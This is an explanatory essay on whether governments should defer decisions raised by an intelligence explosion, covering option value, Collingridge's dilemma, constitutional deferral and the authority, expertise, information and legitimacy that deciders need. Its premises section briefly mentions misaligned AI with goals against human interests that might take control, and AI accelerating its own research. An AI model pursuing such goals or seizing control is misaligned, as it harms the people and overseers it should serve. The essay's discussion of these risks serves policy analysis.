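# Deferring a decision versus deferring the capacity to make it well

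## The argument for leaving hard questions to later

Fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may soon confront governments with questions they have barely begun to discuss, such as who may own the resources of the asteroids, or what rights a conscious computer program would have. One response, informally called punting, is to leave these questions to later people, who will know more and have much better AI to help them. Punting can mean that a government puts off answering a question, or that it puts off building the institutions and expertise needed to answer it well.

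The case for leaving hard questions to later starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and then science generally, so that decades of progress happen in years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for this possibility by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In March 2025, the research labour that AI systems could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, the product of an approximately 10-fold gain from more efficient models and a 2.5-fold gain from additional computing hardware. While AI does little research, that growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

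MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or slightly less than one doubling a year. Their formula accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating work. To allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, they raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own development, research effort still rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. This margin is wide enough that the conclusion would hold despite large errors in the inputs, but it depends on the assumption that AI can replace nearly all human labour.

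Human deliberation would not speed up to keep pace with technological progress. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an equivalent comparison, in which that century's technology arrives on its actual dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

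### How fast AI is improving

The usual measure of AI ability is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The paper reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

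Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse, extrapolating the slower rate, expected AI to automate many month-long expert tasks within three to six years. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in less than three doublings, which would take under a year.

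How far to trust these figures depends on what they are used for. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises the more damaging objection that real research is much messier than a benchmark. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. So 27 hours is a poor guide to how long a model can be left alone with a messy project, and the under-a-year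 figure for month-long tasks is probably too short for such work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on how much AI contributes to its own improvement. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

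Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people tend to merge. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, which Davidson thinks the new evidence strongly supports. The second is that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This would happen only if better models supply more research labour, the extra labour is useful even when the computing power for experiments stays fixed, and the extra research improves AI enough to keep the loop going. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still prevent the extra labour from being useful, and that the matter could go either way. Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

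### The premises

The danger that gets the most attention is misalignment, in which AI systems have goals that conflict with human interests and might take control. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many others, which they call grand challenges. These include new weapons, from engineered pathogens to swarms of insect-sized drones. A small group with an automated army might seize a state, and a regime might use loyal AI to make its values permanent. Societies would have to decide what they owe to digital minds and who may claim resources in space. Competition could reward whoever takes the most risks, and AI-generated persuasion could damage public reasoning. Sharing the new wealth is another challenge, and there will be others that nobody has thought of yet.

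MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the following sceptical argument that none of this needs work now, in order to reply to it.

1. Most of these challenges will arrive only after superintelligence exists.
2. If that superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and the other challenges will no longer matter.
3. If it is aligned, so that it does not work against human interests, people can use it to solve the other challenges.
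4. So only alignment needs work now.

The argument rests on a sound economic point. Searching for new drugs by hand today helps only in the years before drug-discovery AI arrives, because the AI's output will then far exceed that of the earlier effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the same reasoning for advanced nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape human preferences, both of which they expect late in the process.

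But the premises support the conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Premise 3 is about what people *can* do with an aligned superintelligence, while the conclusion depends on them doing it in time and on the people who control the system wanting the problem solved. Premise 1 is about when a challenge arrives, but the best chance to deal with it can come much earlier.

### The replies

Some challenges will come before AI can help with them. AI that can distort public debate may well arrive before AI that can competently govern such systems. Seizures of power may also come too early. Taking over a country must be easier for an AI with willing human helpers, who have money and positions of their own, than for an AI acting alone, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human-led takeovers to become possible first. Afterwards, nobody could ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power,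 because the people who had seized power would control it. A few challenges might themselves be postponed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval, which would give people time to think with better tools.

Other challenges will arrive later but can be shaped now. States are settling norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large a drone army a country later builds. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so a clause drafted this decade could still be in force when large-scale space mining begins.

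Time lags matter too. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. People also take time to train. If humans stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe, and a minister who first hears of digital minds halfway through an intelligence explosion may never catch up. Positions of power also change hands slowly. Political terms last for years, chief executives stay about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or more, so most of the people in power when superintelligence appears will have taken up their positions before it does.

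Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of getting all the world's power and resources, and otherwise gets nothing. A guaranteed 20% share gives it the same amount on average, but it will prefer the guarantee if it values that share at more than a fifth of what it values the whole, which is ordinary risk aversion. The United States and China might both agree to such terms today. Once one of them has won, sharing would mean giving up part of what it already has, so it would no longer have this reason to agree. Philosophers call not knowing which position one will end up in a veil of ignorance.

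Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the winner would no longer have a reason to honour it. Both sides would have to commit in advance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very challenging. This is less of a problem in their domestic example. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, and rules adopted now would be in place before anyone knew whom they would block.

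Finally, early work can change the AI help available later. Good data and well-framed questions could bring useful assistance forward by a few months, which is a long time when research moves that fast. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest publicly available models, and governments can start revising such rules at any time. How developers specify a model's behavior will influence whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or argues back. It also matters whether the public has access or only the leaders of a few AI companies. All of this bears on the "can" in premise 3.

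### Two kinds of deferral

The time-lag reply differs in kind from the ones about early challenges, precedents and bargains. In those cases somebody has to settle part of the question itself in advance, by writing the weapons norm or fixing the shares. Somebody who presses the point about time lags can grant that the question will come late. They can even grant that an aligned superintelligence will know the best answer. Their worry is about the means of deciding: whether there will be officials who understand the answer, a body with the authority to adopt it, and parties who accept that body's ruling. These may take years to create, and the work has to begin that much earlier, whatever the answer turns out to be. (The reply about AI assistance falls partly on the same side, since a ministry's ability to consult a strong model is one of the means of deciding.)

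MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to separating a decision from the capacity to make it well when they discuss nanotechnology. They see limited value in preparing for it now, but recommend that at least some people develop expertise in it because it could affect other challenges. This approach leaves the question for later while training people who could answer it.

Deferring a decision means leaving a question for later people to answer. Deferring the capacity to decide means putting off building the institutions, expertise, information channels and legitimacy those people will need to answer it well and make the answer last. A government can defer a decision without putting off that work.

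Nobody today knows enough to say how resources in space should be divided, or what a fair share of the asteroid belt would be, and states could reasonably leave that open for decades. Meanwhile, they could set up a body with an agreed membership, a trained staff and a recognised power to rule on claims. If they put off both, superintelligent advisers might quickly work out an excellent division that nobody was entitled to adopt, while the company with the first mining fleet took whatever it could reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever first settles a star system could probably defend it against later arrivals, so the initial allocation of star systems could last indefinitely.

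## When a decision can safely wait

Leaving a question to later people is safe when five conditions hold.

1. The default, which is what happens if nobody decides, is tolerable.
2. There is no lock-in meanwhile, meaning that no outcome becomes very hard to reverse before the later people get to choose.
3. Those people will know more about the question than anyone knows today.
4. They will be able and willing to act on what they know.
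5. Waiting costs little compared with what people learn from it.

Hardly any real question fully meets all five conditions, so anyone using the list has to weigh them against each other. Economists worked out much of the method in the 1970s, but they assumed that whoever decided later would be competent and would want the same things.

### Option value

Suppose the owner of a wilderness can preserve it or build on it. Building is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year. If nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the wilderness, preserving it has the added benefit of letting the owner find out before choosing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this kind of case.

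Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a planned highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that even a planner with no aversion to risk will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace every uncertain quantity with its average.

Economists call the extra benefit of waiting option value or, more exactly, quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

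Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment, and the firm should build at once. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that investing makes sense only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

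The term "option value" is used for two different measures, and confusing them leads to bad advice. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning adds to the value of preserving. A later measure, from the economists Dixit and Pindyck, also subtracts what one could have gained by acting now. If that net value is positive, one should wait. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, as the EA Forum's *Option value* points out, because acting now may still be worth more.

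In Pindyck's example, the firm is certain to act on the new price. Suppose instead that its managers might be deadlocked or distracted by then, so that it would build after a price rise only with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth $386 times *q*, and the firm should wait only if *q* is above about 0.78. Few firms change enough in a year to fall below that. But officials who leave a question for a decade or more know much less about who will decide it and what those people will want.

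### A worked example

Imagine a choice between two irreversible options that are equally likely to be right. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing, so choosing now is worth 50 on average. Waiting costs 10 and reveals which option is right. With probability *q* the later decider can use the answer and gets the full 100. Otherwise nobody decides, and the default follows, which is worth 20. The value of waiting is therefore

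100*q* + 20(1 − *q*) − 10 = 10 + 80*q*.

This is more than 50 only if *q* is above 0.5.

| Chance that the later decider can use the answer (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of the better course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 (choose now) |
| 0.4 | 42 | 50 (choose now) |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 (either) |
| 0.8 | 74 | 74 (wait) |
| 1 | 90 | 90 (wait) |

The standard analysis corresponds to the bottom row, where waiting gains 40 over choosing now. *q* determines how much of that gain remains, and it depends on the later people's capacity to decide.

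Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 makes waiting worth 32 more, but a sensible government gains only 24, because at 0.4 it would have chosen now and got 50, while at 0.8 it would wait and get 74. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.5 gains it nothing, because waiting is then worth only as much as choosing now.

That changes if choosing now is impossible, for example because no existing body has the authority to choose. The government then has to wait, so every increase in *q* adds value, even when *q* is low. Going from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth the full 32. Many of the questions an intelligence explosion would raise are probably like this, including how to divide up the asteroid belt.

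### Defaults that are hard to judge

The worse the default, the more capable the later decider has to be. If the default in the example were worth 60 instead of 20, waiting would be at least as good as choosing now even if *q* were zero. If it were a disaster worth −100, waiting would make sense only if *q* were above 0.8.

With digital minds, nobody knows which of these cases applies. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a future in which powerful agents create conscious digital minds as tools, possibly in vast numbers. If nobody settles what such minds are owed, their owners will in effect decide. That default is harmless if the minds feel nothing and terrible if they suffer, so whether it is tolerable depends on the question being deferred.

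A government in this position can choose a default without answering the question. For instance, it could restrict the mass production of systems that might be conscious until researchers understand them better, then lift the restriction if the worry proves unfounded. Such a rule has drawbacks, and later governments would have to be able to repeal it easily.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Lock-in often happens without anyone choosing it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can control it fairly easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

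In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling recount an example Collingridge gave about energy planning. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right, even though no one ever decided that society should use that much electricity.

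Collingridge's main advice was to prefer technologies that are cheap to change if they turn out to be mistakes. Many small units are safer in this respect than a few huge ones, and low fixed costs are safer than high ones, though a society that follows the advice gives up some economies of scale. The advice only helps while there is still a choice of designs, before everyone has bought the same one.

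The dilemma seems to count against waiting, because control over a technology declines as knowledge about it grows. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) reviewed about forty years of experience and concluded that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, and defines control as a mix of technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. One can be lacking when the other is not.

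Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example. Its worst accidents are poorly understood because they are rare and have complicated causes, but control over the technology is strong. There are few plants, technically competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone objects to strict safety rules in principle. Engineers can build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure they are guarding against. Parson judges the overall safety record a success, but warns that a few decades with few deaths cannot prove that a rare catastrophe is under control.

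Cars are a milder case. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later, which worked tolerably well once they understood the pollutants. The hardest cases were products that did harm in unexpected ways. Chlorofluorocarbons were in wide commercial use when scientists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer, so regulators had to deal with both new science and an established industry. Parson also names AI as a technology so loosely defined that regulators may struggle to aim rules at the right target.

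Deferring a decision requires treating knowledge and control differently. Knowledge about a technology usually grows as people use it, but control over it usually weakens unless somebody works to maintain it. A government can do that work before it knows what rules it will want. Collingridge offers limited practical help with this. Genus and Stirling object that he paid too little attention to how institutions make decisions about technology and never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how to give those people real influence.

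### What waiting teaches, and what it costs

Some questions do not get easier with time. Further research might leave philosophers as divided as ever on whether a computer program can suffer, and a government that waited for them to agree would have learned little to make up for what it lost by delaying. In the worked example, waiting is certain to reveal the right answer. If the later decider would instead pick correctly only three times in four, *q* would have to exceed 0.73 before waiting made sense. At three times in five, even a perfectly capable decider would do no better than someone choosing now.

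New knowledge can also make a good agreement harder to reach. In the 1990s Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on presidential power because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under those limits. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, treat this as a damaging mistake caused by poor information. It was a mistake for the party, but the party's ignorance helped anybody who wanted a restrained presidency, because by 2000 the party would probably have lost interest in the limits. A deal between the United States and China to share the gains from AI would similarly lose its appeal once one of them had won.

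Delay can do great harm even when everything else favours waiting. For example, a regulator can tighten limits on air pollution from power stations at any time, and the evidence improves every year, but people die in the meantime. Parson cites estimates that coal-fired electricity caused 23,600 deaths from respiratory illness in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. Based on these figures, one more year without the new controls would have meant about 10,000 more deaths. If the cost of waiting in the worked example were 30 instead of 10, *q* would have to exceed 0.75.

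Waiting can also mean losing an opportunity. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) distinguishes benefits that shrink gradually during a delay from opportunities that disappear entirely, and notes that reversibility is a matter of degree. Treaty negotiations, such as those expected on outer space, are opportunities of the second kind, since the next round may be decades away.

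### Constitutions that leave matters to later law

Constitution-makers have deferred decisions for more than two centuries, and their experience is some of the best evidence on whether later people make the decisions left to them. They often use what Ginsburg and Dixon call a "by law" clause, which names a subject and leaves its content to the legislature. Burundi's 1962 constitution, for example, left the rules for acquiring and losing citizenship to statute.

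Ginsburg and Dixon examined 981 national constitutions and checked whether each left any of 120 issues to later law. Of these, 579 (59%) did so at least once. Citizenship was the most common subject, followed by the qualifications for becoming a legislator. Constitutions with at least one such clause had an average of 3.88. The practice has become more common since the Second World War.

Deferral reduces both decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which can be great enough to threaten the whole constitution. Rival factions can often agree that a rule is needed and settle its content later. Error costs arise when a rule turns out worse than its drafters expected. They fall when the people choosing have better information and can correct mistakes by an ordinary vote.

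Ginsburg and Dixon argue that deciding straight away and revising later may be no better than waiting, because constitutional provisions are hard to undo. In 1982 Canada adopted a clause, extremely controversial at the time, that lets legislatures override some rights. By 2006 a proposal to stop its use attracted little support, because people had come to see the clause as part of the system. Scheduling an early review does not necessarily help either. Iraq's constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, but forming the committee alone took nearly a year, and the divisions that had blocked agreement remained.

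Constitutions with more "by law" clauses have tended to last longer. In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each extra clause was associated with about a 5% lower risk of the constitution ending. This is weak evidence that deferral makes constitutions last. Ginsburg and Dixon argue that drafters have more reason to defer when they expect a constitution to last, so expected durability could explain the deferral. They also suspect that very heavy deferral shortens a constitution's life.

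Australia's constitution of 1901 let parliament decide who could vote in federal elections and how, but included interim rules that would apply until parliament acted. Elections could therefore go ahead even if the new parliament was slow to legislate. It passed its first franchise law in 1902.

The drafters of Iraq's constitution were rushed, and their country was bitterly divided. They left the design of elections and much of the scheme for sharing oil revenue to a parliament that had not yet settled how it would work. Parliament did not pass a basic election law until 2009, and it still had not passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. By then the Kurdish region had claimed the authority to pass its own oil law. Leaving so much undecided may also have made control of the government more important, which Ginsburg and Dixon suggest is one reason the parties took nine months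 to form one after an election.

Australia had both a tolerable default and a legislature able to act, so the contrast cannot show which mattered more. Ginsburg and Dixon recommend writing interim rules whenever drafters defer a high-stakes matter. Interim rules protect against delay, but they do not help a weak legislature make a good final decision.

The people left to settle deferred questions also have to divide their attention among them. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 new laws and 56 complementary legislative acts to put it fully into effect. Congress was supposed to write them, but it was split among so many parties that none has ever held a majority, and much of the work went undone or fell to the president, the courts and the states. Deferring fifty hard questions at once might overwhelm a competent body, even if deferring any one of them would be reasonable.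 An intelligence explosion could leave governments with a similar backlog.

Drafters rarely leave a question to the legislature without instructions. Of 81 clauses about who may vote, 58 required the legislature to pass a law and 64 limited what the law could contain. So a government can settle the part of a question it is confident about and leave the rest open.

### Deciders who would not use the option

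The worked example treats *q* as a single number, but *q* would vary between futures and is likely to be low in those where the default is worst. Writers on the long-term future have argued about this in connection with human extinction. Someone unsure whether humanity's future will be good on balance might still want to prevent extinction, because extinction is final and survivors can decide later whether to carry on. Winston (2023) replies in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* that a world bad enough to be worth ending would be very unlikely to contain people able and motivated to reflect, coordinate and end it.

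Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point about whether to settle space. Later people would refuse for moral reasons only if they had good enough values, a sound enough understanding of what settlement would bring, and enough unselfishness and coordination to hold back. A little progress on each would not be enough. But people who met all these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly decent way, so they would have less need of the option to refuse. Indifferent or malicious agents would not use it. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

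A change to the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the good one, *q* is 0.9 and the default is worth 60. In the bad one, *q* is 0.1 and the default is worth −20. Waiting is worth 86 in the good future and −18 in the bad one, for an average of 34, while choosing now is worth 50. Calculating instead from the average *q* of 0.5 and the average default of 20 would overstate the value of waiting by 16, making it appear equal to choosing now.

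The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it was originally made only about preventing extinction. One commenter on Winston's post complained that the title wrongly suggests that preserving options never works. Several of the critics also accept that some option value remains. Lukas Gloor, whom Winston quotes at length, thinks that most future suffering would come from events that accidentally pass a point of no return, but he still grants that option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important.

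Winston concludes that people should put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and the numbers support this. Each increase in *q* is worth three times as much in the bad future as in the good one, because the default it replaces is much worse. Raising *q* in the bad future from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the average value of waiting from 34 to 58, which is more than the value of choosing now. Raising *q* may also be much harder in the bad future, since training more experts would not help if the people in charge did not want to listen to them.

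Other commenters on Winston's post also raise that difficulty. One points out that keeping options open includes keeping open the possibility of losing control and ending up with the worst outcome. Another does not trust humanity to choose well even after long reflection, because many people hold values the commenter finds horrifying. That disagreement is as much about what is good as about who will be competent, and better institutions could not fully resolve it.

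Choosing now is not always better, however. The worked example assumes that a choice made today is irreversible, but most laws and treaties can be reversed. A ruler who would ignore good evidence in ten years could also abandon an agreement signed today. Fear of bad deciders is a reason to settle a question early only if the settlement would bind them or keep them from gaining power. Rules that prevent any small group from taking complete control of a government might keep them from gaining power, but a detailed plan for dividing up the asteroids would neither do that nor bind them.

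## What the capacity to decide well consists of

In the worked example, one number, *q*, stood for everything about the later deciders. Four things determine how high it is. A body must have the legal authority to decide, staff with enough expertise to understand the question, and channels that bring them the relevant information. It also needs legitimacy, meaning that the people bound by its decisions accept its right to make them, even when they dislike the result.

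In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments start building this kind of capacity for AI now. Governments would avoid overregulating AI in the short term while preparing to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. The argument rests on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
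2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption is a reason to defer decisions about AI, and the fourth is a reason not to defer building the capacity to make them well. Someone could accept the first three and still wait if a government could build a good regulator in a few months. Winter and Bullock answer that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible but lawful powers all take years, though they do not estimate how many.

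They call the strategy radical because they want governments to spend almost without limit on it. They think a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would still be worth its cost because so much depends on the outcome. This argument is more convincing for money than for political capital, which they also want governments to use freely. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so one AI bill may well displace another.

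### Legal authority

Authority makes a decision binding on people who disagree with it. Winter and Bullock imagine a consortium of AI companies that writes better safety standards than any government could. If it later became urgent for every company to follow one of those standards, the consortium could not force a company that refused.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has the same weakness. The proposal, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts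 text. But the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but society can do so only through some body with the power to decide.

Of the four parts, authority is probably the quickest to create in an emergency. Watney, who runs public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, notes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the United States created NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a national education programme within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. Watney expects similar moments in AI policy. When one comes, legislators will use whatever proposals are ready, and if nobody has prepared good ones, they may pass symbolic laws or rules that the industry wrote.

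Powers that a legislature grants early can go out of date. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend letting an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition as the technology changes. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, so that a legislature can settle a response in advance.

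Flexible powers have a price, since agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. Bullock (2026) concedes that agencies could abuse new powers.

### Expertise

A body with authority but little expertise may choose badly or adopt what the regulated companies suggest. It may also make the right decision and fail to carry it out. Watney gives the example of a government accidentally leaving a loophole in its enforcement of semiconductor export controls for months.

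Governments can hire individual experts fairly quickly if they can pay enough, but they usually cannot pay enough for AI experts. Private pay can be orders of magnitude higher, and Bullock cites offers from Meta worth ten figures. Winter and Bullock want governments to recruit more and better people than today's rules require, so that they are already in place if a model is suddenly found to threaten national security. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. That comes close to hiring experts only when they are needed, though someone would have to choose the members and give them security clearances beforehand. Watney points out that the United States has no quick way to clear the foreign-born researchers who founded and staff many of the leading AI companies.

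A group of newly hired experts is also less useful than one that has worked together. Some of an agency's knowledge is in its habits and its memory of earlier cases, which people acquire by doing the job. This is one reason Winter and Bullock want governments to test advanced models now. Each test produces facts about a model and gives the agency practice in running tests and sharing the results securely. They would also subsidise independent testers such as METR, so that some of the expertise would exist outside government.

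Better AI will probably make expert advice much cheaper. Officials would still need to know enough to ask sensible questions and to notice when two AI advisers disagree for an important reason.

### Information channels

Even good experts can judge only the evidence they see, and much of the evidence about advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. Winter and Bullock distinguish two kinds of rules for obtaining it. Transparency rules make companies publish information, so universities and campaign groups can help analyse it. Reporting rules make companies send information to a government agency in confidence, so it can include trade secrets and security details.

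The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring companies to report such things as safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

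A channel also needs somebody competent to receive the information. American states can pass transparency laws, but Winter and Bullock think most lack the means to handle detailed confidential reports securely or make much use of them.

Reporting rules work only for what a company knows and is willing to write down. Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps, but many laws protect only those who report a crime or a breach of regulations. Winter and Bullock use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to explain why this protection is too narrow. The model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning could have done great harm and would probably have been legal. California now protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address them. A bill in Congress, the AI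 Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who tell an appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

In a crisis, a government with enough authority could demand a company's files overnight. But it could not obtain several years of earlier reports to compare those files with unless somebody had already collected them. Agencies would also struggle to coordinate. Winter and Bullock doubt that departments could quickly set up secure ways to share sensitive information.

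### Legitimacy

Political scientists distinguish specific support, which is satisfaction with what an institution decides, from diffuse support, which is a more general loyalty that survives unwelcome decisions. Legitimacy is diffuse support. In December 2000, the US Supreme Court stopped a recount of votes in Florida, which settled the presidential election. Al Gore, the losing candidate, conceded the next day, even though he said he strongly disagreed with the ruling.

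When an institution lacks this kind of support, the losers don't accept that its ruling settles the dispute. They may ignore it, or wait for an election and reverse it. Watney warns that if one party becomes too closely identified with an AI policy, the other will define itself in opposition and dismantle the institutions when it takes office. *The Legitimacy-Conferring Capacity of Constitutional Courts*, a study based on a survey experiment about European courts, argues that courts with public support can also move opinion towards their rulings, whether they uphold or oppose a government's policy.

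The best evidence on whether legitimacy can grow before a hard question arises comes from research on courts. *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998) compared public attitudes in 18 countries, many of which had only recently created their high courts. It found that older courts were generally better at linking satisfaction with particular rulings to lasting support for the court itself.

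Their likely explanation is that an older court has had time to please one group after another. People tended to give courts credit for rulings they liked without penalising them for rulings they disliked, so the credit could build up. For instance, a court that pleased a different tenth of the public each year would need ten years to please everyone once. If so, age helps only because it gives a court time to decide cases.

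The data support only a tentative conclusion, because Gibson and colleagues compared courts of different ages at roughly one point in time instead of following courts as they aged. Governments may also have abolished or replaced some unpopular courts before they grew old, which would make age look more helpful than it is.

Later research suggests that good founding documents are not enough. *Constitutional Design And the Perceived Legitimacy Of Court Systems* covers more than 120 countries from 1990 to 2020. It finds no evidence that the public is more likely to see courts as legitimate where the constitution guarantees judicial independence or fair trials. The level of democracy, national income and the courts' independence in practice explain the differences better. The designer of a new regulator can do little about democracy or national income, but a government can refrain from interfering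 with the regulator's early decisions.

Older is not always better. *Constitutional recency and support for judicial review* reports an American survey experiment in which people were more willing to let a court strike down a law, even one they supported, if the court relied on a state constitutional provision from the twenty-first century rather than the nineteenth. More tentative results suggested that the age of the whole constitution mattered less than the age of the provision. The preference for recent provisions is compatible with the finding about older courts, which concerns the institution rather than the rule it applies. An established body with a recent mandate might do better than either a new body or an old one relying on a very old law.

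The US Supreme Court is probably not too unusual to offer lessons to others. Gibson and colleagues found that other countries' high courts could be held in similar esteem, and Driscoll and Nelson, in *There is no legitimacy crisis*, also conclude from research on Latin America that the US court's public support is not an anomaly.

So an institution can probably earn some legitimacy in advance by deciding smaller cases well. A body that will one day divide up the asteroid belt could start with disputes over landing sites on the Moon. But all these studies concern national courts, whose rulings citizens already have many reasons to obey. An international body would also have to satisfy governments that could withdraw, and the court research doesn't show that governments would respond as the public does.

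Another possible source of legitimacy is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and recommend an answer. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, suggests an assembly or a referendum on whether to let AI systems build their own successors. The closest thing AI companies have tried is much weaker. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide the company's model, Claude. Being consulted may make people feel better about a decision, but Lovely objects that the companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice, and compares the exercise to market research.

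### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

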